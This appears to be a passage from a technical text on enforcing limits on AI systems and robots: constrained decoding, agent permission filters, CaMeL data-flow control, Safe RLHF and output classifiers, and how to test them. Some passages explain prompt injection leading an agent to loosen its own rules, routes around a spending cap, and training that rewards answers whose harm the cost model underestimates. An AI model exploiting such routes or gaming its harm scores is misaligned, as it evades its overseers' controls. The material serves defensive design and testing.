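Software that reads a model's output needs it in a fixed format. The usual choice is JSON, a notation that puts named values inside braces, and a schema specifies which names must appear and what type of value each one takes. Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program called a grammar engine works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and masks the others:

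new probability = old probability / α for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others

Here α is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose a calendar tool accepts only objects such as {"minutes": 30}, with a whole number as the value:

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Sure 60%, { 30%, The 10% | { 100% |
| {"minutes": | 30 50%, half 30%, 180 20% | 30 71%, 180 29% |

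Between these two steps, the schema allows only one name, so the model has no choice. At the second step, the mask removes "half" because it is not a number, but keeps 180, which is a valid number even if the user asked for a half-hour meeting.

This is a preemptive shield whose safe set contains every unfinished text that some further tokens could complete. The premises of the guarantee are much easier to meet than for a robot, whose movements can be disturbed by a wet floor or a gust of wind, because the next state is exactly the old text plus the chosen token.

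A valid beginning can still lead to an invalid output, because developers limit output length and a valid ending may need more tokens than remain. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) lists such cut-off outputs as an exception to its guarantee, along with refusals of unsafe requests. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, avoid these cut-offs by treating tokens as a budget. Their decoder estimates the length of the shortest valid ending and rejects any token after which that ending would no longer fit. They prove that it returns a valid output whenever the initial estimate is within the limit. The estimate may be too high, and the decoder then rejects some outputs that would have fitted.

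### Engines that enforce only part of a schema

The guarantee also requires the engine to enforce the schema the developer wrote. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well engines do this, using about 10,000 real schemas and an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features. On the test suite, XGrammar allowed some invalid output in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in only one. However, Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

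When a schema contains a rule that the engine does not support, the engine can reject the schema or ignore the rule. Rejecting the schema preserves the guarantee for every schema the engine accepts. Ignoring the rule lets the developer proceed, but without that guarantee. In Geng and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's service rejected unsupported schemas. It accepted only 9% of the hardest group of schemas, and its output was valid for all of them. Guidance accepted 60% and produced valid output for 41%, though with a much smaller language model.

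Unenforced rules were still a problem in October 2026. *DConstrain* (2026) examined 305 schemas that its own system had rejected because they combined alternatives in difficult ways. XGrammar accepted 298 of them in its strict mode. For 124, a search found a complete JSON text that XGrammar allowed but the original schema did not. These schemas are unusually hard, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary schemas have this problem.

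A developer can restore the guarantee by running a separate validator on the finished text. Because a program can always determine whether an object fits the schema, the validator can withhold every invalid object from the software that would use it, though some requests will then get no answer.

### Training a model to follow a schema

The alternative is to train the model to produce the right format without a mask. In 2024, OpenAI reported that training alone brought its new GPT-4o model to 93% on a benchmark of complex schemas, and that adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%. An older GPT-4 model scored less than 40%.

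Retrying after a failure corrects occasional slips, but it may never help with a schema that the model consistently gets wrong. If failures were independent, a model that succeeds 93% of the time would fail three attempts in a row in only 0.03% of cases. But *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found that the format failures of small models persisted across repeated samples at three levels of randomness.

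Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to follow a schema. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a schema validator to compute a detailed reward for each output. Training on this reward makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. Newer models come close to full compliance even without strict enforcement. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), GPT-5.6 followed the schema in 98.8% of about 2,760 cases with the strict setting off. At that rate, a service that makes a million calls would still receive about 12,000 invalid objects.

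Training has an advantage that a mask lacks, because it can also teach the model to fill in the right values. Ahn, Son and Yu (2026), in *STAGE*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18,560 examples of extracting data from reports. They then compared it with the untrained model, each with and without XGrammar's mask:

| Model | Follows the schema | Individual values correct | Whole object correct |
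|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no mask | 92.1% | 69.1% | 38.4% |
| Untrained, mask | 95.2% | 66.9% | 34.3% |
| Trained, no mask | 98.2% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained, mask | 94.1% | 88.5% | 74.5% |

Training improved every measure. The mask improved the untrained model's format, but slightly reduced its accuracy and increased its typical response time by about 9%. The 95.2% in the second row is well short of a guarantee. Only 0.2% of those outputs failed to parse as JSON, so cut-off text explains little of the shortfall. The engine probably failed to enforce some rules in schemas it had accepted.

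The mask's apparent harm to the trained model is less certain. XGrammar could not process 53 of the 851 test schemas, and Ahn and colleagues left these out of the untrained model's scores but included them in the trained model's.

The gain in correct values also depended on the test documents resembling the training data. On 194 real documents from another benchmark, training raised schema compliance from 78.0% to 84.9%, but the share of correct values fell from 39.1% to 34.5%. Similar errors appeared on a set of invoices, and Ahn and colleagues say the likely reasons are that the training examples contained no empty fields and few long lists.

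### Valid objects with the wrong contents

A format guarantee covers only what the schema specifies. With constrained decoding, all five of Chavan's small models followed the schema on all 14 tasks. Without it, two of the models wrote the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers. Constrained decoding fixed this completely because the models had read the prices correctly and only the type was wrong. Another task required two tool calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, and constrained decoding did not change this because the schema accepted a list with one call.

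A stricter schema could have required both calls, but it could not have ensured that the second was useful. A larger model did produce both calls under the mask, but its email contained only the numbers 1 to 5.

Some rules are decidable, but the usual grammars cannot express them. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from business process diagrams, where a grammar can guarantee well-formed JSON but still permit an arrow that the diagram notation forbids. A separate program can check for such arrows after the model has finished, but no program can check in the same way whether the diagram describes how the business works.

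Larger models make fewer format errors, but many of their values are still wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, followed the schema in 99.3% of responses, but only 79.8% of its values were correct and only 46.9% of its objects had every value correct. The scoring marks "United States" as wrong where the reference answer is "American", so some of these errors would be harmless in practice. The company that built the benchmark also has a model ranked sixth.

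### Whether the mask lowers accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding also makes answers worse. Reddy, Walker and colleagues argue in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) that it can, because it forces the model to continue from text it would rarely have written. Asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in JSON, a model using constrained decoding answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote an unconstrained draft first and then a constrained answer, it gave the correct solution, x = 14. Across six models and four datasets, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

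The mask can also change which valid output the model produces, because it allows any token that could lead to a valid ending, however unlikely the model is to reach one. Suppose a model is equally likely to start with A or B and, without the mask, would finish validly 1% of the time after A and 99% after B. The mask raises the share of valid outputs that start with A from 1% to 50%.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, nevertheless prove that masking can't reduce accuracy if the prompt, the preceding reasoning and the required format stay the same. The probability of the correct output becomes

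P(correct output with mask) = P(correct output without mask) / Z

where Z is the product of the α values along that output. Each α is at most 1, so the probability can only rise or stay the same, provided the mask allows the correct output.

The two positions are compatible because the proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. Suppose a model replies in plain text 98% of the time and is right in 90% of those replies. In the other 2% it starts with a brace, as the software reading its output requires, and is right only 30% of the time. A mask that forces every reply to start with a brace raises the share of replies that are both correct and in the right format from 0.6% to 30%, but it lowers the share that are correct in any format from 89% to 30%.

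Much of the accuracy loss comes from the request for a structured format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. The request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and reformat afterwards recovered most of the loss. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy from the request, although one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did much worse when a mask enforced formats other than JSON.

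The largest reported loss probably has another cause as well. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave a small model 200 requests to schedule meetings. When the prompt asked for JSON, every output followed the schema and 91.5% were correct. When the schema was enforced, every output was again valid but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Since the unmasked outputs were already valid, a mask for the same schema and prompt should have changed little. The prompts may have differed, or the engine may have enforced details that the schema leaves open, such as field order. Ray therefore treats the result as a property of the whole system, including its prompt and software.

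Tighter schemas can improve accuracy when the developer knows something about the answer. For example, Nguyen and colleagues restricted answers to exactly four letters in a task that asks for the last letters of four words. Such limits improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. A calendar schema with a maximum of 60 minutes would have blocked 180, but it would still have allowed 60 when the user asked for 30.

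### Permission rules and spending caps for agents

A tool call consists of a tool's name and arguments, so a program can check the call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (2025) writes each rule in three parts: an event that triggers the check, a condition, and what to do if the condition holds. For example, before an agent makes a payment, a rule checks whether the amount exceeds a threshold and, if so, asks the user to confirm. *Progent* (2025) wraps an agent's tools in code that applies such checks to every call. Its rules allow or forbid calls based on their arguments, and can specify a fallback for blocked calls.

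A filter can enforce a rule exactly, but the rule usually stands in for a limit that requires judgment. For example, a company may want its agent to send only appropriate emails. No program can decide which emails are appropriate, so the company may allow only emails to its own staff. A filter enforcing that rule will still allow an insulting email to a colleague, and it will block a necessary one to a supplier. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, which are easy to get wrong when people write them by hand. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it doesn't prevent false or harmful text in the agent's replies.

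Rules tailored to each task would block fewer necessary actions, so Progent can have a language model write them from the user's request and update them as the task proceeds. The filter then enforces those rules exactly, even if the model chose them badly. The risk is greater with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. According to the same review, these instructions can lead the model to relax the rules when it updates them. It would be safer to let the model tighten the rules by itself but require the user's approval to loosen them.

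Spending is one of the easiest limits to enforce exactly. As with any cumulative cost, the filter keeps a running total, and it allows a payment only if

amount already spent or reserved + maximum cost of this payment ≤ cap

The robot in an earlier section could enter a corridor where every exit would exceed its cost budget. A shopping agent rarely has this problem, because it can always choose to buy nothing, which costs nothing. The exception is a commitment that keeps costing money, such as a rented server. The filter must then reserve enough money to pay for the server until it can be shut down.

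The formula includes reserved money because agents can act at the same time. If two agents share $120 and both check the balance before either pays, each can spend $100. Reserving the money as part of the check prevents this. The formula uses the maximum cost because fees or exchange rates can change the final charge. Every payment must also go through the filter, because a cap on the payment tool doesn't limit total spending if the agent can order goods on account through an email tool.

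### Controlling which data can reach which tool

Some violations depend on where information came from. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to email that file to an outsider. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible-looking email containing confidential data. CaMeL, the system it builds on, tracks the data itself.

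One language model writes a short program of tool calls from the user's request alone, before anything untrusted enters its input. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails, files and web pages. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks those labels before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting notes to Bob, whose address is in the notes. The program reads the notes, has the second model find the address, and calls the email tool. If an attacker has planted an outside address in the notes, the second model may return it. The email tool's rule requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the notes, so the software blocks the call even if neither model recognises the attack.

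As with JSON, the guarantee covers only the written rule. If the second model returns the wrong colleague's address, and that colleague is allowed to read the notes, the email still goes out. The design also makes some tasks harder, such as "do whatever my manager's latest email asks", because the program is written in advance and its steps would depend on text that the first model must not read.

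CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the software that runs the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. It recommends a language designed for such proofs.

### Safe RLHF: a cost budget for harmful answers

A program can always determine whether text contains a banned word, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest enforcing such bans by masking. But a safety warning may need a banned word, and dangerous advice may use only ordinary words. Limiting harmful content therefore requires judging meaning, and developers train models to do this.

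Developers commonly train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. Safe RLHF trains the language model to maximize its average reward score while keeping its average cost score within a budget. A further penalty keeps the language model close to its original version. Training uses PPO with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier, as it did for the robot policies described earlier.

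The budget is a weaker guarantee here than it was for collisions. A cost model learned from comparisons can give harmless answers negative scores, in which case Markov's inequality no longer applies. If 99% of answers score −1 and 1% score +50, the average is −0.49, which meets a budget of zero. Scoring every harmful answer 1 and every other answer 0 would stop harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones, but would treat mild and severe harm alike.

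The average also depends on the prompts, just as the driving policy's crash rate depended on how often roads were icy, but users can choose their prompts. If one training prompt in 10,000 asks for a certain kind of dangerous help, a model that always provides it adds only 0.0001 to an average cost that counts harmful answers, but someone who sends only such prompts gets a harmful answer every time.

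Later methods change the constraint or the training. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the plain budget with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD constrains the distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the problem by supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty instead of the adjustable multiplier. A constraint on the distribution can catch rare, severe harm that doesn't show up in an average, and a high-confidence guarantee accounts for the limited number of test answers. But both rely on a measure of harm, so if the cost model gives a harmful answer a low score, the answer counts as safe. Training can make this worse by rewarding the language model for finding answers that look helpful and whose harm the cost model underestimates.

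*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. Applying the trade-off at runtime makes it easier to adjust, but the limit remains soft because the harm score is still a learned estimate.

### Output classifiers

An output classifier is a separate model that scores an answer for harm, and the system blocks the answer if the score is above a threshold. Even if the blocking never fails, the guarantee covers only answers that score above the threshold, so harmful answers that score lower can still get through.

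Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Some of these refusals may have been warranted, so this is an upper estimate of the increase in needless refusals. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse about 3,800 more. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

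*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares that design with three newer ones. The original evaluates the user's input and the model's output separately, while the newer classifiers evaluate the whole exchange. In the version meant for production, a small classifier first reads the language model's activations, which the model has already computed. A second stage combines this classifier's output with that of a separate, larger classifier. This version was the most robust of the four and used the least compute, and its refusal rate on real traffic was acceptable.

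A two-stage filter saves compute when the lighter first stage clears most exchanges. If the second stage adds 25% to the compute for an exchange and examines only 5% of exchanges, it adds 1.25% on average. However, the second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first clears. If the first stage misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 4% of those it receives, the system misses about 5% in total. Designers can therefore set the first stage to flag exchanges readily and use the second to correct its false alarms.

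The research team had people search the four systems for weaknesses and recorded how many high-risk vulnerabilities they found per thousand queries and how long the searches took. These measures suit a judged limit better than a single miss rate does, because users who want harmful answers can keep trying. If a classifier misses 1% of harmful answers and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts is 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since people learn from failures and operators can suspend accounts.

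Training and classifiers can also work together. For a given set of prompts,

P(harmful answer reaches the user) = P(model writes one) × P(classifier misses it)

If training reduces harmful answers to 2% of attack prompts and the classifier misses 5% of those answers, a harmful answer gets through on 0.1% of attack prompts. The 5% must be measured on the harmful answers that this model still writes. A miss rate from a general test set may be too low, because the requests that still draw harmful answers after training may also be the hardest for the classifier to recognise.

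## How to test a budget and how to test a filter

A budget limits average cost, so engineers test it by estimating that average from a sample of episodes. A filter's guarantee covers every case as long as its assumptions are true, so they test it by checking each assumption and searching for a single counterexample. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers methods for both, including sampling-based estimates of failure probability, formal methods and runtime monitoring.

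### Estimating an average cost

The basic test of a budget runs the finished policy for n new episodes and computes the mean cost m and the standard deviation s. If n is large and extreme costs are not too rare, the true mean is, with about 95% confidence, no higher than

m + 1.645 s/√n

The policy passes if this upper bound is within the budget. Suppose the budget is 10, the measured mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 20. After 200 episodes the bound is 10.3, so the test is inconclusive. After 300 episodes with the same mean and standard deviation, it is 9.9, so the policy passes. Engineers should fix the number of episodes in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

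Comparing only the measured mean with the budget is a much weaker test. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 2% of episodes and zero in the rest has a true mean cost of 2, twice a budget of 1. A test of 200 episodes contains four costly ones on average, but about 24% of such tests contain two or fewer, which puts the measured mean within budget. If engineers test five saved policies with this flaw and keep the one with the lowest measured mean, it has a 74% chance of appearing to comply.

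The upper bound catches this policy in 98% of tests, but it fails when the costs are rarer and larger. A policy that costs 1,000 in 0.2% of episodes also has a mean cost of 2, yet about 67% of 200-episode tests contain no costly episode. The measured mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so the upper bound is also zero and the policy passes with no apparent uncertainty.

### The rule of three

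A better bound uses the number of trials without a violation. If the trials are independent and each has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean trials, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,400 trials if one violation occurs.

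The rule also gives a bound on the mean if no episode can cost more than some maximum M. After n episodes without cost, the mean is at most 3M/n, so demonstrating a budget of d takes

n ≥ 3M/d clean episodes

If the maximum cost per episode is 100, about 300 zero-cost test episodes are enough to show with 95% confidence that the mean cost is within a budget of 1. If the maximum is 1,000, it takes about 3,000. If there is no maximum, no number of zero-cost episodes is enough without an assumption about how rare the largest costs are. When costs can take any value from 0 to M, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound on the true mean by adding M√(ln 20/(2n)) to the mean measured over n episodes. With M = 100, reducing that margin to 0.5 takes about 60,000 episodes.

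Requiring a test with no costly episodes also rejects good policies. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 0.5% of episodes averages 0.5 per episode, half of a budget of 1, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 episodes without a cost. If engineers run 2,000 episodes, they can accept up to 12 costly ones and still keep the chance of passing a policy that exceeds the budget below 5%. The good policy then passes about 79% of the time.

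The trials must be independent. A thousand steps in one episode share the same floor, load and weather, so they provide far less evidence than a thousand separate trips. If engineers retrain the policy after a failure, the count starts again because the earlier clean trials were run on a different policy.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, developers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. To estimate a death rate this low to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without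 an injury could be enough to show that the car's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

These distances also assume that the test resembles later use. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list response to the study, Thomas (2016) added that the cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers they are compared with. Many incident-free miles on sunny motorways are little evidence of how safely a car will drive on icy streets.

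### Sampling rare conditions more often

Simulation lets engineers produce dangerous conditions on purpose. Importance sampling does this, then corrects the result to reflect everyday use. Suppose 0.1% of a car's trips are icy, and the driving policy crashes on 10% of those trips and no others. The policy then crashes on 1 in 10,000 trips overall, so 2,000 ordinary simulated trips have an 82% chance of containing no crash.

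Instead, engineers can make half of the 2,000 trips icy. About 100 of them end in a crash. Ice is now 500 times as common as in reality, so each icy crash counts as 0.1/50 = 0.002 of a crash:

estimated crash rate = 100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 1 in 10,000

The estimate has a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about a million trips to match that.

The method works badly when the engineers are wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the policy also crashes on one dry trip in 20,000, which raises its true crash rate by half. The simulation includes only 1,000 dry trips, so it has about a 5% chance of containing such a crash, and the estimate usually leaves out a third of the risk. If a dry crash does occur, it counts as almost two crashes, and the estimate jumps to about 11 in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage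 and studies it in language models. Engineers can sample from a second model that produces harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. An answer that the second model almost never writes can have a very large weight.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends drawing part of the sample from everyday conditions as a precaution. If half of the trips come from the everyday mix, no trip can count as more than two trips. DNV's method trains a statistical model to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, samples heavily near it, and then computes an upper bound on the failure probability. The bound depends on a realistic simulator and on correct probabilities for each condition. According to *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), realistic tests of autonomous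 systems rarely have an explicit model of those probabilities.

Subset simulation needs less prior knowledge of where the failures are. It splits a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones (*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, 2025). For a robot that hits a wall once in 10,000 trips, the stages might be stopping within 50 cm of the wall, within 20 cm, within 5 cm, and hitting it. If one trip in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of the trips at each stage reaches the next, the probabilities multiply to 1 in 10,000. A few hundred simulated trips are enough for a rough estimate of each probability, because each stage starts from trips that reached the one before.

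### Searching for the most likely failure

The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes estimating a failure probability from two kinds of search. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail, while most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable such sequence. Either search can disprove a filter's guarantee with one counterexample, but finding none does not prove the guarantee.

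Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), a reinforcement learning algorithm controls the environment instead of the vehicle being tested. At each step, the algorithm picks a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the vehicle responds. The simulator then returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the vehicle has failed. The algorithm earns more reward for failures that arise from likely disturbances.

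The braking robot shows why likelihood matters. Suppose it now has two distance sensors and its filter trusts the shorter reading. Each sensor independently has a 1% chance of reading 0.2 m too far at the last moment for braking, and one trip in 1,000 takes place on a wet floor. There are two ways to make the robot hit the wall:

| Disturbance | Probability | Logarithm | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
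| Both sensors wrong at once | 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | 0.89 m/s |
| Wet floor | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | 1 m/s |

The search sums the log probabilities along each failing run and picks the run with the higher total, which is the one on the wet floor. The engineers then know to correct the braking assumption before buying a third sensor.

Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system and found the most likely ways for it to allow a midair near miss. A second version of the method searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. This is useful for testing an updated filter, because it can find situations that the old filter handled and the new one does not.

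These searches also work on commercial systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a related sampling method to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both found rare failures where ordinary random testing had found none. The study then looked for patterns of sensor noise shared by the failures, which helps engineers trace many failures to one cause.

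### Proving the filter's logic

A filter is usually a much smaller program than the policy, so engineers can try to prove that it meets its specification. Model checking, which explores every state the filter can reach, is practical for a small shield such as the one for the hot-water tank. For larger programs, engineers write a mathematical proof and have a separate program check each step.

Such proofs used to take experts years, but language models have greatly reduced the effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that for any input under 64 MB,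 each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor with modelled Linux behaviour. The work took a few weeks.

A proof of this kind would show that a filter never crashes in the middle of a decision. It would not show that the decisions are right, since a filter that approves every action never crashes either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that when software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, it rarely triggers the failures automated tools detect. Engineers need to prove the stronger property that every action the filter lets through keeps the system in the safe set.

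Even then, the specification can be wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark of programs with formal specifications and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a language model that had to formalise the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and the false statement becomes provable. A filter's proof could contain the same mistake if it assumed, for instance, that the distance to the wall is always greater than the stopping distance.

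Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, also warn that a proof may be about a model of the program rather than the program itself. An easy check is to run both on the same generated inputs and compare the results. For a filter, that means giving the proved model and the installed software a million states and proposed actions, and investigating every case where one allows an action that the other blocks.

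Every proof also relies on software and hardware outside it. The Ethereum Foundation lists what must still be trusted in proofs about part of a system called SP1, including the formal description of the processor, the tools that translated the code, and the theorem statements and axioms. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library, on large numbers of generated inputs and finding a memory error in the runtime software underneath it. For a robot, the list also includes the floor, the brakes and the sensors, which no proof about code can test.

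### Testing the filter's assumptions

Each premise of the guarantee set out earlier needs its own test. The first premise is that the written limit covers the harm that matters. To test this, people who did not write the limit can list harmful outcomes and check whether the filter would allow any of them. For the braking robot, this might have revealed the shelf sticking out past its front. A start-up test then checks that the system does not move unless it starts in the safe set.

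Engineers test the model of motion against logged data. For every recorded step, they compute the range of next states the model allows and check that the real next state was in it. Suppose the filter relies on a braking deceleration of at least 2 m/s², and all 3,000 recorded hard stops reached it. Gentle stops don't count, because they don't show how hard the robot could have braked. By the rule of three, at most about 1 in 1,000 hard stops is weaker than 2 m/s², as long as conditions stay the same. At 50 hard stops a day, a weaker one could still happen about every 20 days.

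The size of the margin can provide more evidence than additional test stops. If the weakest of the 3,000 stops reached 2.6 m/s² and the engineers know what limits the brakes, they have a good physical reason to trust the assumed 2 m/s². If the weakest reached only 2.01 m/s², a slightly worn tyre could make the assumption false.

Sensor fault injection means feeding the filter wrong readings on purpose. Engineers add an offset to a reading, freeze it, delay it or drop it, and increase the fault until the system breaks the limit. A filter that allows for errors of up to 0.2 m must prevent every collision when the error is within that range. With an error of 0.3 m, the robot could start braking as late as 0.9 m from the wall and hit it at 0.63 m/s. Engineers also check that the system detects faults beyond the allowance, for example by comparing sensors, and stops early. Injected faults should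 be as large, last as long and recur as often as they might in use, unlike the small movement Boeing tested for MCAS. The same procedure works for actuators, with weak brakes, stuck valves or late commands.

A search for states with no fallback uses the falsification methods described above. For a barrier function h, the search looks for a state in the claimed safe set where

max over actions a of [ h(f(s, a)) − (1 − α) h(s) ] < 0

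Any such state is a counterexample, because no action meets the filter's condition there. If the engineers had used the distance to the wall as h, with α = 0.5, the search would find the state 0.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, where the best action gives −0.09. This flaw affects about 9% of states within 2 m of the wall and moving at up to 2 m/s, so 100 random samples would almost certainly include an affected state. Smaller flaws tend to be near the boundary of the safe set. In a test of adaptive cruise control, DNV checked a safe set computed from a simplified model against a more realistic model, and the failures were concentrated in a small region near the set's boundary.

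The filter must also meet its deadline on every cycle. A filter that averages 28 ms against a 50 ms deadline may still occasionally take 60 ms. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day, so if one in 100,000 is late, about nine are late each day. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one in a million is late takes 3 million cycles without a miss, or about 83 hours under the heaviest load. Analysing the longest possible path through the code can give a true maximum. If neither the test nor the analysis is practical, a separate timer can apply the brakes whenever no decision arrives by the deadline, and engineers can test the timer by deliberately stopping the filter.

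Finally, testers try to bypass the filter. They list every route by which a command can reach the motors, including manual control, maintenance tools and the seconds after a restart, and send a forbidden command along each. For a software agent with a spending cap on its payment tool, they would try to order goods by email. The test should cover every operating mode, since Uber's setup switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking only while the automated system was driving.

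Several of these tests give only a statistical answer, so the evidence for a hard guarantee is weaker than the proof. If five assumptions each fail on at most 1 trip in 1,000, the system could still break its limit on up to 5 trips in 1,000. To be 95% confident in all five figures together, engineers need 99% confidence in each, which raises the number of failure-free trials per assumption from about 3,000 to about 4,600. Separate tests are still worthwhile because 4,600 hard stops on a test track cost much less than the trips needed to produce 4,600 emergencies, and because a failed test shows which assumption was wrong.

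### Testing under changed conditions

For a budget, the main question under distribution shift is how the average changes with the mix of conditions. Engineers can measure the mean cost separately in each condition and combine the results. Suppose a driving policy costs 0.5 on a dry trip and 20 on an icy one. With a share q of icy trips, its average is

0.5(1 − q) + 20q

The average cost exceeds a budget of 1 once more than 2.6% of trips are icy. An operator who expects 1% of trips to be icy now but 10% in a hard winter can see in advance that the policy will exceed the budget that winter. This calculation covers only conditions that someone thought to measure, and each condition needs enough episodes of its own.

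A filter's guarantee does not depend on that mix, so engineers test each assumption at its stated limit, with the heaviest load, the weakest brakes and the slowest response. They then test several limits together. The filter must prevent every violation in all these tests. Engineers also test beyond the limits to learn how badly the system fails. It is better for a robot to touch the wall gently on a slightly wet floor than to stop braking altogether because its optimisation has no solution.

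Testers should try the worst proposals they can find on a filter, because a careful policy may not expose a wrong assumption. These can include random actions, constant full acceleration, and the actions of a policy trained with a reward for breaking the limit while the filter is on. If that last policy succeeds in a simulation where all the assumptions hold, the filter has an error. If it succeeds only when an assumption is false, the engineers learn which assumption is easiest to exploit.

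### Runs with the filter on and off

Testing with the filter on shows how the whole system performs, but not what the policy has learned. A second set of runs without the filter shows how much the policy depends on it. Engineers should record violations as well as success, because some of the spacecraft policies described earlier docked almost as often without their filter but broke the speed limit in most steps.

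Simulations with and without the filter should share the same starting states and random events, so that engineers need to repeat only the episodes in which the filter intervened. Suppose the filter intervenes in 50 of 10,000 simulated episodes, and 20 of those 50 break the limit when repeated without it. The policy alone would then fail in 0.2% of all episodes. The other 30 episodes stayed within the limit without the filter, so 60% of the episodes with an intervention contained only false alarms. Both figures require 50 extra runs instead of 10,000.

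Turning the filter off may be too dangerous in a real vehicle. Engineers can instead leave it on, record what the policy proposed, and simulate what would have happened if the vehicle had done it. Kalra and Paddock describe developers running similar simulations after a human test driver takes over, to find out whether the car would have crashed. The result depends on the simulator, especially on how it predicts other drivers' reactions.

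### Monitoring in use

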